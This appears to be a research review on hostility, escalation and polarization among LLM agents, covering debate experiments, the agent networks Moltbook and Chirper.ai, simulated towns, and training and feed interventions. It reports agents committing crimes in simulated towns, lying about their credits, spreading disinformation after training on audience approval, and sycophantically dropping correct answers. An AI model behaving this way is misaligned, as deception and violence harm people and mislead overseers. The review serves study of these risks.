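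Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, likewise found that the outcome depends on the models. Pairs of models decided who was to blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from Reddit. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash initially disagreed on 46.4% of them. They reached agreement on more than half of these within four rounds, almost entirely because Gemini changed its initial verdict. It did so in 41.2% of all conflicts, compared with 0.6% for GPT-4.1.

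In the figures above, both models answered at the same time. When they took turns, so that one saw the other's verdict before giving its own, GPT-4.1 followed the other model much more readily. An agent may be less likely to adopt another's answer once it has stated its own.

Qian's measurements support this explanation. Before answering, Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it later chose an average probability of 45.9%. Once its answer was in the conversation, that probability was 93.0%. In a related result, Batra and colleagues found that a peer's message had more influence on an agent when it was labeled as the agent's own earlier answer. Moving the message to a different place in the prompt made almost no difference.

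### How the results fit together

Models can become more confident and agree more during the same debate. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect and could change their answers. A model that switched answers usually became more confident in its new answer, and one that defended its old answer did not become less confident.

Assigning confident debaters opposing sides keeps them disagreeing because their task requires it. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters had to keep arguing for their side whatever they read, while Shu's judges had no such requirement and could adopt the majority's verdict. Assigning sides doesn't always work, though, and copies of Nvidia's Nemotron that were given opposite positions began to agree with each other.

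The type of question also affects how much disagreement discussion can remove. On a factual question, a mistaken agent can find the right answer on its own, which explains much of the agreement in Shu's experiment. Agents can't settle opinion questions this way, but models with similar training may hold similar opinions before they start talking. If they do disagree, they can still persuade each other, as Geng and colleagues found. The difference between facts and opinions therefore explains only part of the conflict between the studies.

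The studies also measure different things. Shu and Batra and colleagues counted answers, Prasad and Nguyen asked debaters whether they expected to win, and Qian compared what agents said about each other's messages with the answers they held. Agents may raise many objections while agreeing on the conclusion, or change their minds completely while remaining polite. An experimenter therefore has to ask for their answers separately, before and after the debate, to know whether it has divided them.

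### Which debaters resemble partisans?

Prasad and Nguyen's debaters come closest to resembling online partisans. After hearing each other's arguments, both opponents became more confident that they would win, much as partisans may leave an argument convinced that they won it. But the experimenter assigned the debaters their sides, while partisans usually believe in theirs. The study also didn't measure whether the debaters disliked their opponents or took more extreme positions.

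The groups that became unanimous more closely resemble people talking within a single camp, such as the like-minded groups in Colorado. But the Colorado groups also became more extreme in their views, and a verdict on a piece of code can't be extreme in that sense.

In their hostile replies, Qian's agents criticized each other and kept their answers, much like partisans. But partisans disagree before they start arguing, while much of the disagreement between Qian's agents came from the tone instruction. That instruction could change from one reply to the next, and the agents' stated agreement changed with it.

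## Public social networks for AI agents

Public social networks for AI agents are far larger than any laboratory simulation, but they have no control condition. Thousands of people each bring their own agent, whereas in most debate experiments a researcher chose the models, the questions and the number of rounds. It is often hard to tell whether a hostile post on these networks came from the agents' interaction, an owner's instructions or a person posing as an agent.

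### How Moltbook works

Moltbook is a forum modeled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that the owner installs a file that instructs the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follow it. The agent checks its feed and may comment or post. Owners also write files that set their agent's personality and beliefs, which is why *When Agents Talk* (2026) likens the agents to programmable personas.

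The number of agents depends on whether one counts registered or active accounts. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, report about 2.6 million registered agents in February. But registration meant little, because one person could sign up any number of agents with a simple script. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites the security company Wiz, which found that 1.5 million claimed agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. Only 120,811 accounts posted anything in the first 40 days. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, describe a data set covering a longer period, with about 185,000 active agents, over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

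In March, Meta agreed to buy Moltbook and move its team to Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Curry (2026), in *Meta Buys AI Social Network Moltbook as Superintelligence Labs Expands*, noted that Meta might take the site offline, but agents were still posting there in early May.

### How much people steered it

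Writing an agent's personality file is normal use of Moltbook, but some people also posted as agents themselves. This took little skill because the site's database was unsecured at first. In one famous post, an agent seemed to urge others to develop a secret language that humans couldn't understand. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people staged the post. For such reasons, *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) presents its findings as patterns on the site rather than clean evidence about independent agents.

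Li tried to estimate human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any moment. The coefficient of variation measures how irregular the gaps between posts are:

CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (average gap)

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classifies as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classifies as human-influenced.

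Moltbook's shutdown of about 44 hours after the security breach provides some support for this method. Owners had to reconnect their agents afterward, and attentive owners would presumably do so first. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

But irregular timing doesn't prove that a person was involved. An agent that wakes on a perfect schedule but posts only half the time, at random, would score about 0.7, which is outside Li's autonomous range. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of their study. These agents were plainly automated, with typical gaps of less than four minutes between actions. The 54.8% therefore probably includes scripts that ran without anyone prompting each post.

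Li also traced six viral themes, including claims of consciousness and a crustacean religion called Crustafarianism, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent. This is weak evidence because Li could classify the first author's timing for only four of the themes. Since only 15.3% of agents count as autonomous, four agents picked at random would all fall outside that group about half the time.

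### How much of the content was harmful

In their April 2026 study, Zerhoudi and colleagues rated 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments for harm.

| Rating | What it covers | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral discussion | 39.2% |
| Edgy | Irony, exaggeration, mild provocation | 33.3% |
| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hate speech | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | Appeals to fear, excessive flattery, anti-human rhetoric | 17.3% |
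| Malicious | Scams, privacy leaks, instructions for abuse | 7.2% |

The last three categories add up to 27.6%, but most of this is manipulation and scams. The toxic category, which is closest to the hostility of online partisans, is only 3.1%.

Politics was the most toxic topic. The researchers rated 35.6% of political items as toxic and only 0.2% as safe. But agents rarely discussed politics. Political items made up 0.3% of the total (7,642 items) and included only about 2,700 of the 78,110 toxic ones. Abstract discussions of subjects such as philosophy and power included about 29,000 toxic items, although only 5.4% of those discussions were toxic.

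To rate the posts and comments, the researchers started with 44,376 posts that two human experts had labeled, and validated the labels with GPT-5.1. An embedding model then turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. For each rating, the researchers calculated 20 typical points from the labeled posts. They gave every other post or comment the rating of its nearest point.

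This method can rate 2.5 million items with little effort, but the texts it treats as similar often share only a subject. It may place a warning about a scam near actual scams, and a courteous post about immigration near insulting ones. The near absence of safe political items suggests that this happened. The method can also miss hostility that depends on context, such as a sarcastic compliment, because it rates each item alone. All the labeled examples were posts, while most of the rated items were comments, and the researchers give no error rate for extending the labels.

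Ten of the 30,528 authors produced 20.5% (141,258) of the toxic, manipulative or malicious items. The ten received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, a ratio of 368 to 1. Agents rarely downvoted anything, so this ratio doesn't mean that they particularly liked harmful content. Across the site, posts received about 163 upvotes per downvote and comments about 785. On Reddit, downvotes are typically 10–20% of all votes.

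Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the scarcity of upvotes to the agents' checklist, which at first had no step for voting. In March, a new version added an instruction to upvote whatever they enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the researchers had just four days of data after the change.

### Comments without conversations

An argument can escalate only if both sides keep replying, and agents on Moltbook rarely did. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. Only 3.3% of the links between commenters and authors ran in both directions, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. Li found a lower figure, 1.09%, in a smaller data set.

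The comments often had little to do with the posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human arguments, which found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases and disagreement in only 0.01%. The classifier may miss some ways agents disagree, but open argument seems to have been very rare.

Li and colleagues also report that agents ignored community feedback and did not become more like the agents they interacted with. No agent stayed influential for long. The study appeared about three weeks after the site opened, so it could have missed slower changes.

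This is partly because the software's checklist did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts until about March 1. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of whether agents would escalate in a long argument, since its agents had so few long arguments.

### Do replies spread hostility?

In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (June 2026), Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha reported what happened when agents did reply. They used a classifier to label 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. The classifier agreed with human judgment on 84% of 300 test items.

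Negative posts received an average of 1.54 comments each, 3.6 times as many as neutral posts. But the replies to negative messages were mostly neutral.

| Message being answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

When the researchers shuffled the replies at random, 19.6% of those paired with negative messages were negative. The real figure is ten points higher, so some negativity does carry over. It should fade quickly, however. If each reply depends only on the message it answers, the chance that the second reply in a chain is negative after a negative post is

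0.297 × 0.297 + 0.534 × 0.174 + 0.170 × 0.113 ≈ 0.20

The three terms cover a negative, a neutral and a positive first reply. The result is almost the same as the site-wide share of negative comments, 19.6%, so the original post's effect has nearly disappeared.

Even the ten extra points may not reflect contagion, since two agents discussing a security breach will probably both sound negative. Negative sentiment also includes sadness and complaints, not just hostility. When Ben Chaabane and colleagues removed the most active tenth of agents, the share of replies to negative messages that were also negative fell from 29.7% to 23.5%, so very active accounts accounted for part of the effect. The comparison with people is indirect because the researchers relied on earlier studies of human networks instead of running the same analysis on human posts.

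Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 29.8% of toxic comments appeared under toxic posts. They suggest that the share is low because commenters inject toxicity into harmless threads, but it is high if only about 3% of posts are toxic. Even if toxic posts attracted 3.6 times as many comments as other posts, only about 10% of toxic comments would appear under them by chance. Agents may have been answering insults with insults, or a post and its comments may have received similar toxicity ratings because they shared a subject.

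Anti-human manifestos look more like content that people prompted agents to post. Li found that 97.1% of this content was in new posts rather than replies. Its share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after the restart. Li attributes the decline to people no longer prompting it, though a passing fad would produce a similar decline.

A few accounts can distort how a platform looks. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all on February 5. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Someone could flood the site with hostile comments in the same way, though the comments from these four weren't necessarily hostile.

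On balance, Moltbook's hostility comes more from busy accounts posting hostile content than from agents escalating as they reply to each other. But accounts outside the top ten still wrote about four fifths of the harmful items, so busy accounts don't explain all of the hostility.

### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is an older network that resembles X. Each agent usually starts with a written backstory and then chooses its own actions, which makes the owners' influence easier to separate out. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analyzed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

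These agents showed homophily, being 1.91 times as likely to follow agents whose posts resembled their own. Unlike the agents on Moltbook, they also seemed to influence each other. The similarity between connected agents rose about sixfold in a year, even among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Trending topics could have caused some of this increase, and the study included no experiment to rule that out.

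Backstories still predicted agents' opinions. A model given only an agent's backstory predicted whether the agent was for or against humans with an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 80 out of 100. Adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbors raised the score only to 83. For political leaning, the score rose from 64 to 69.

About 31% of agents wrote at least one toxic post. Moderately toxic agents wrote most of these posts, so toxicity was less concentrated than on Moltbook. Toxic agents had only a slight tendency to follow each other, with an assortativity of 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. Of the agents that wrote toxic posts, 80% got slightly more engagement on their other posts, while the remaining 20% got far more engagement on their toxic ones.

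Humanity was a major subject of toxic posts. Agents used hashtags such as #KillAllHumans and #SaveHumanity, and their views of humans clustered at the two extremes.

GPT-4o Mini labeled the agents' political leanings, and human annotators settled cases that had no majority. By these labels, 7,185 agents leaned liberal and 943 leaned conservative. Conservative posts were more toxic on average. Whether the camps avoided each other depends on the measure. Among 1,988 agents with clear leanings, links between the camps were 66% rarer than expected by chance, compared with 47% in the human Twitter data. But assortativity, which accounts for how many links each camp has, was 0.13, compared with 0.58 for people. These results could both occur if the 310 conservatives in this group had few links overall.

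Hashemi and Macy also tested a prompt they call Chain of Social Thought, which asks an agent to consider the harm a post might do before deciding whether to share it. They asked 500 agents that had written toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. Agents given this prompt were 43% less willing to do so.

The researchers measured what the agents said they would do and did not check what they posted afterwards. The other agents had no extra thinking step, so some of the effect could come from pausing to think rather than from the reminder about harm.

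### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Emergence AI, a company that builds agents, ran simulated towns where it could control which models the residents used. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five identical towns for 15 days. Agents could read live news and use the internet. They had roles such as scientist or conflict mediator, had to earn energy to survive, and could vote on new laws. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the software gave agents tools for all three.

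Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own post about the study.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead in about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |

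A town's level of violence did not predict whether it collapsed. The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 46 crimes a day, but every Gemini agent survived. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed each other, but they died because they failed to do what they needed to survive.

Akkil and colleagues count 237 violations in the mixed town, fewer than the 352 in the company's post. They attribute 216 of the 237 to two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira. A third Gemini agent in the same town committed only three, so the model alone doesn't explain Flora and Mira's behavior.

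Other agents' behavior also depended on the town. Violations made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more law-abiding neighbors restrained them. Or the Grok agents may have had fewer attacks to respond to.

The evidence that Claude agents behaved worse because of their neighbors is much weaker. They committed no crimes in their own town and three in the mixed one, out of 8,168 actions. Three crimes are too few to support Emergence AI's interpretation that safe agents learned coercive tactics from their peers. Crime in the mixed town eventually leveled off, but seven of the ten agents had died by then, so the leveling off doesn't show that the agents learned restraint.

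Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the record of their credits and found 18 cases of deception in the peaceful Claude town, more than in any other town. Typically, an agent asked others for credits, falsely claiming to have none left. The town's agents also cast 98% of their 332 votes in favor of proposed laws, so the lack of conflict may partly reflect a habit of agreeing.

The company ran each set-up several times and saw similar outcomes, but the figures come from one run per town. The models were also not equally matched, since Sonnet is not Anthropic's smallest type of model, while the others were fast or small versions their developers offer as cheaper options. Placing one agent of each model in a town with the same scripted neighbors would show more clearly how much of the violence was a reaction to other agents.

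## Training and design choices that reduce escalation and polarization

An agent in a simulated town may turn violent because of its model, its instructions or the other agents, and a developer can change any of these. Researchers have tried to reduce escalation and polarization by changing how they train the model, what they tell it, what it reads and what role it plays. Many of these changes help, but often only a little. Some may also make agents agree too soon, which is a problem if they are supposed to catch each other's mistakes.

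### Training a model to win an audience

Developers train language models partly by rewarding some outputs over others. If the reward is an audience's approval, a model may learn to inflame or mislead people because doing so wins approval. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

El and Zou had each model write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions of each, and 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. They then trained the model on the version most personas preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the personas thought of both versions.

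After training with text feedback, Qwen's campaign statements won 53.0% of comparisons against the untrained model's, and Llama's won 54.9%, where 50% would be a tie. GPT-4o also checked the messages for harmful content. This table gives the share it flagged before and after this training.

| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
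| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in social media posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |

The populist rhetoric comes closest to partisan hostility. Before training, one statement called the candidate a "defender of our Constitution". After training, the candidate was running against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

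Most of these changes are modest, though they look larger in the study's summary. The summary reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, while Llama's rate fell. It also pairs results from different models, a 4.9% gain in vote share for Llama and a 22.3% increase in disinformation for Qwen.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from competition. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.1% of the time, but the share that misrepresented the product still rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Training a model on randomly chosen versions of its own text would show whether any such training has this effect. People preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, but El and Zou didn't test the campaign statements on people.

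This result suggests that training agents on likes or votes may make them more inflammatory, even when they are told to stay truthful, as they were here. It doesn't show escalation between agents, because the competing messages never answered each other. Choosing the training text more carefully may help. When Hu and colleagues left out sentences that praised the author's own group or attacked other groups, training on partisan tweets no longer made their model more biased.

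### Training agents to cooperate

Developers can also train agents by having them play against each other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained agents built from sequence models, a class of neural networks that includes language models, each against a varied set of partners. No fixed strategy works well against every partner, so the agent learns to adapt to its current one during the game.

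An agent that adapts can be extorted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner can defect often enough to score higher than the agent while still making it worthwhile for the agent to cooperate. But if both players adapt, each can extort the other. Weis and colleagues found that this mutual pressure led agents to cooperate, even though they had no built-in assumptions about how their partners learn.

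The same openness could be a weakness outside training, where an agent may meet a partner that extorts it and never adapts in return. It is also unclear whether the method would make agents more civil in arguments, because arguments have no agreed score to learn from.

### Threats in the instructions

Even a model that usually cooperates may become hostile if it is told in its instructions that the other side is dangerous. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) put 25 agents in a simulated town for three days and randomly divided them into Group A and Group B. The groups had no history or beliefs of their own.

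The researchers continually added statements about the other group to each agent's perceptions and memory. Some described a realistic threat, to safety or resources, and others a symbolic threat, to values or traditions. They ran the town ten times under each of four conditions: realistic threat only, symbolic threat only, both, and neither. When a condition excluded a threat, the statements denied it, so the experiment compares asserting a threat with denying it, rather than with not mentioning it.

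Realistic threat increased hostile acts about twice as strongly as symbolic threat did, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16 in a statistical model of their hourly rate. When agents faced both, symbolic threat added almost nothing (0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01). In one hostile act, an agent arrived late to a discussion, interrupted it and outlined a plan to dismantle Group B.

Hostile acts peaked early and then became less common, even though threatening statements continued. Hateful language in one hour did not predict more hateful language or more hostile acts in the next, so a filter that removes only hateful words might leave the hostile acts unchanged. Agents' bias towards their own group, however, persisted and predicted later hostile acts.

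Agents committed fewer hostile acts after an hour with more non-hostile contact between the groups. The contact may have helped, but Abdurahman and colleagues didn't assign it, so the pattern may partly reflect periods when the agents were already getting along. In further runs, housing the groups in separate areas reduced hostile acts overall, but where one group was larger, it committed most of the remaining ones.

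The experiment ran its agents on Mistral Small because models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 had produced no hostility in preliminary tests. Safety training may therefore have a larger effect in this setting than any of the experiment's conditions. But it doesn't prevent all escalation, since newer GPT and Claude models used nuclear weapons in Payne's tournament.

### Steering a model away from hostility

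Abdurahman and colleagues also tried to change the model's behavior through its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. They had the model respond to 20 everyday encounters with the other group, sometimes with instructions to be hostile and sometimes to be calm. They averaged the activations for each kind of response and subtracted the calm average from the hostile one. The result, scaled to a standard length, is a direction v that represents hostility.

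While the model wrote new responses, they added this direction to some of its upper layers or subtracted it:

h′ = h ± α × v

Here h is the original activations, h′ is the altered activations, and α is the steering strength. GPT-4o then rated the responses to 20 encounters from 1 (not hostile) to 5 (extremely hostile).

At α = 2, steering towards hostility raised the average rating from 1.63 to 4.44. When asked about someone who talked during a movie, the steered model suggested shocking the person with a taser. Steering away from hostility only lowered the average to 1.40.

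The reduction was small partly because the ratings were already close to the minimum. A better test would be to tell agents that the other group threatens them and then steer them away from hostility. The researchers tested steering only on agents in single encounters, without telling them of any threat, so its effect over three days in the town is unknown.

Strong steering can also make the model incoherent. At α = 5, steering towards realistic threat produced fragments such as "escal escal escal" in response to a question about a grocery shopper. The published examples all involve steering towards threat, but steering too strongly away from hostility might have a similar effect.

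### Feeds that reward approval from opponents

A platform's operator may not control the agents' models or instructions, but can still change what they read. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this approach. In the simulation, 500 GPT-3.5 agents with personas from the American National Election Studies shared and discussed news stories for one simulated day in July 2020.

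The study compared three feeds. One showed popular posts from accounts the agent followed, and another showed popular posts from everyone. The third, a "bridging" feed, ranked posts by the number of likes from the party opposed to the author's. The percentages below are converted from E-I indexes.

| Feed | Toxicity score | Comments across party lines | Likes across party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
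| Popular posts from followed accounts | 0.09 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Popular posts from everyone | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Bridging | 0.07 | 66.5% | 41% |

When agents saw popular posts from everyone, they often replied to posts from the other side that upset them. Their replies made those posts more visible, which drew more replies. The bridging feed breaks this loop by selecting posts that opponents have liked, rather than posts that only provoked them. This selection by itself accounts for some of the increase in likes across party lines.

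The bridging feed also shifted agents' conversations toward subjects that cut across party lines, such as LGBT representation in country music. A feed like this could make a platform less toxic just by hiding the subjects on which the parties disagree most.

Larooij and Törnberg's later bridging feed had a much smaller effect, but it ranked posts by empathy and reasoning, and the researchers counted follows instead of comments. The personas may also have contributed to the difference, because Törnberg and colleagues left politics out of the personas of respondents who never discussed it on social media, which probably made their agents less partisan.

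### Showing agents opposing views

A feed can also select posts by opinion. In *Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 50 GPT-4o-mini agents on fixed networks exchanged opinions for 30 days. Each agent heard only from neighbors within two points of its own opinion on a scale from −2 to +2, so a neutral agent could hear from any neighbor, but an agent at +2 never heard from one with an opposing view.

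The variance of opinions rose by 0.584 on a network where a few agents had far more links than the rest. Wang and colleagues then tried two "nudges" on this network. One showed an opposing view to any agent that took a polarized position. The other gave agents with extreme views general reminders such as "Issues are rarely black and white". Both nudges reduced the variance and made agents less similar to their neighbors.

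In May 2026, *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* reproduced this simulation. The variance rose by 0.590, almost exactly as much as in the original. The researchers then changed only whose opinions the agents read. This table gives averages over five runs, which started with a variance of 2.13 and a correlation of about −0.20 between neighbors' opinions.

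| Opinions shown to agents | Final variance | Final correlation between neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 2.72 | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.43 | 0.45 |
| Opposing | 1.80 | 0.41 |

Showing agents opposing views left the variance in their opinions 34% lower than showing them similar views, and 16% lower than at the start. This suggests that the agents mostly didn't respond to opposing views by moving further away from them. With random views, the variance still rose, but more slowly than with similar ones.

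Agents still came to resemble their neighbors in every condition. Neighbors who read opposing views may have moved towards the middle together, which would make them less extreme without mixing agents of different opinions. A platform could therefore become less polarized and still have local clusters of agreement.

The agents also could not stop listening. Piao and colleagues' agents, which could drop their contacts, hardly changed when instructed to seek out diverse opinions, so showing agents opposing views may work much less well if they can cut off contact.

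The effect of a feed also depends on how active the agents are. In another experiment in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, recommended posts seemed to have no effect on activity until the researchers raised the limit from 12 actions per turn to 20. One recommendation algorithm then produced 16.9 actions per turn, compared with 15.6 for a chronological feed. When agents had to act realistically and think first, they took only about two actions, and the difference between feeds disappeared. A test of a calmer feed could also miss a real effect if its setup restricts how much agents do.

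### Reminding agents of their own opinions

Wang and colleagues' agents read a reminder of their previous opinion each time they reconsidered it. EASE tested whether this made them more stubborn by running the agents with and without the reminder on a platform where they could post, reply, repost and like. The variance in their opinions rose from 2.13 to 2.99 with the reminder and to 2.70 without it, an increase about a third smaller.

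Replacing the agents' daily summaries and long-term memory with a simpler memory also helped. With neither the reminder nor the summaries, the variance ended at 2.39. The summaries may turn many messages into one consistent story and so make the agent's next opinion more extreme.

These changes made agents less consistent. Removing only the reminder more than doubled the average change in an agent's opinion per step, from 0.10 to 0.24. The agents may have been responding more to other agents, or they may have lost track of their own opinions. Qian found a similar anchoring effect when an agent's earlier answer stayed in the conversation.

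### When some agents try to polarize the others

The agents in these feed experiments were not instructed to polarize anyone. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) added a few agents that tried to. The study used networks from Reddit and Twitter, with opinions from −1 to +1, and usually made six agents manipulators. Each manipulator took the most extreme version of its existing opinion and posted more often. In the main runs, its opinion also stayed fixed.

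Six manipulators were enough to increase polarization noticeably. They increased it most when the researchers spread them across communities and had them push each community further in the direction it already leaned. This resembles group polarization, except that the researchers planted the extreme voices.

The researchers then tried two kinds of moderator. Neutral moderators always posted neutral content. Contrarian moderators opposed whichever side was stronger among their neighbors:

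o = −sign(Σ o_u)

Here o is the moderator's opinion and the o_u are its neighbors' opinions. The sign function keeps only the direction of the total, so the moderator's opinion is −1, 0 or +1. If its neighbors are at +0.1, +0.2 and −0.1, their total is only +0.2, but the moderator still argues for −1.

That explains why contrarian moderators could increase polarization when there were no manipulators. They brought extreme opinions to agents that barely leaned either way. When manipulators attacked highly polarized networks, contrarian moderators generally worked better than neutral ones. A contrarian whose opinion was only as strong as its neighbors' lean might avoid increasing polarization, but the researchers didn't test one.

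They also tried changes that applied to the whole network:

- adding neutral content to what agents read
- showing them random earlier posts
- giving them links to strangers
- having them ignore half of the posts from agents with strong opinions
- making every agent more active

Making everyone more active worked especially well against manipulators because it stopped them from dominating the conversation. When there were no manipulators, showing random earlier posts seemed more effective than adding neutral moderators. None of the measures fully undid an attack, which is partly to be expected because the manipulators kept posting and their opinions were fixed.

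When agents ignore posts from other agents with strong opinions, they are as likely to miss a polite, well-supported argument as an insult, because the filter depends on the strength of the author's opinion rather than the tone of the post.

A low polarization score can also be misleading. On the Reddit network, opinions often moved almost entirely to one side, which can lower the variance without making agents more moderate. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues therefore also measured how far opinions were from neutral on average, as Piao and colleagues did.

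### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Developers can also decide how readily each agent gives in to the others. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested this in debates about questions with correct answers. Their instructions set each agent's agreeableness on a scale from 1 to 8. A "troublemaker" (level 1) reasons independently and disagrees when it has reason to, while a "peacemaker" (level 8) puts harmony ahead of accuracy.

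Without these instructions, pairs of agents often failed to settle on the right answer when one of them already had it. Two copies of Llama 3.3 failed in 86.4% of such cases on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and three copies failed in 49.4%. These failures include debates that stayed split, so the figures don't show how often the agent with the right answer gave in.

Agents that abandoned correct answers more often also had higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring method, because GPT-5-mini assigned the scores and was instructed to treat switching to another agent's answer without independent reasoning as a sign of sycophancy.

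Assigning roles to the agents had only a small effect on accuracy. For CommonsenseQA, the table compares the best and worst combinations of roles with debates in which agents had no set role.

| Debaters | Worst combination | No set role | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen3-32B | 82.0% | 83.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 | 79.0% | 81.0% | 82.1% |

Two peacemakers were the least accurate Qwen pair. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, so that some agents hold their ground and others can still accept a better answer. But two troublemakers did best in the debates between Qwen and Llama. Qwen alone answered 85.5% of the questions correctly, more than even the best pair. Adding a judge to debates without set roles raised accuracy to about 86.5% for both model pairings.

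Roles had a larger effect on MMLU Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, where the best and worst combinations of Qwen and Llama were 5.9 points apart.

### Calmer agents may agree too soon

Some measures reduce polarization by making agents less attached to their opinions. That may help in a political argument, but on a factual question, some agent has to defend the right answer when the others are wrong. The two Qwen peacemakers were only 1.6 points less accurate than the same agents without set roles. But a small change in accuracy can occur alongside a more serious loss of dissent. The accuracy of Shu's panel of judges hardly changed during its debates, even though all dissent from its wrong verdicts disappeared.

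Changing an agent's tone without changing how easily it gives way might avoid this. Qian's friendly instructions made agents express much more agreement, but the agents still rarely changed their answers. The peacemakers' instructions, by contrast, told them to value agreement over accuracy. A developer could tell agents to be polite but to keep an answer until they see a good reason to change it. An experiment to test this would have to measure hostility, accuracy and lost dissent in the same debates.

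The table below sets these measures beside those from earlier sections, in order of where they act.

| Measure | Effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | | |
| Not training on audience approval (El and Zou) | Avoids a rise of 2–3 points in populist campaign statements | Messages win slightly less often |
| Training with varied partners (Weis and colleagues) | Agents learn to cooperate | Adaptable agents are open to extortion |
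| Leaving biased sentences out of partisan training text (Hu and colleagues) | Training no longer increases bias | Tested on one model |
| **Instructions** | | |
| Removing partisan statements from personas (Michailidis and colleagues) | Most segregation disappears | Agents may become less partisan than real voters |
| Encouraging open-mindedness (Piao and colleagues) | About 1% less polarization, not significant | Works better if agents also hear opponents |
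| Reminding agents of possible harm (Hashemi and Macy) | Agents are 43% less willing to repeat a toxic post | Measures only what agents say they would do |
| Removing deadlines (Payne) | GPT-5.2's median peak escalation is 175 instead of 900 | The scenarios also differ in other ways |
| Denying threats from the other group (Abdurahman and colleagues) | Fewer hostile acts | Agents might overlook a real threat |
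| **Activations** | | |
| Steering away from hostility (Abdurahman and colleagues) | Hostility falls from 1.63 to 1.40 out of 5 | Strong steering may make text incoherent |
| **Exposure** | | |
| Bridging feed (Törnberg and colleagues) | Toxicity is 0.07 instead of 0.13 | May hide the most disputed subjects |
| Opposing views (*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*) | Variance is 34% lower than with similar views | Neighbors still come to agree |
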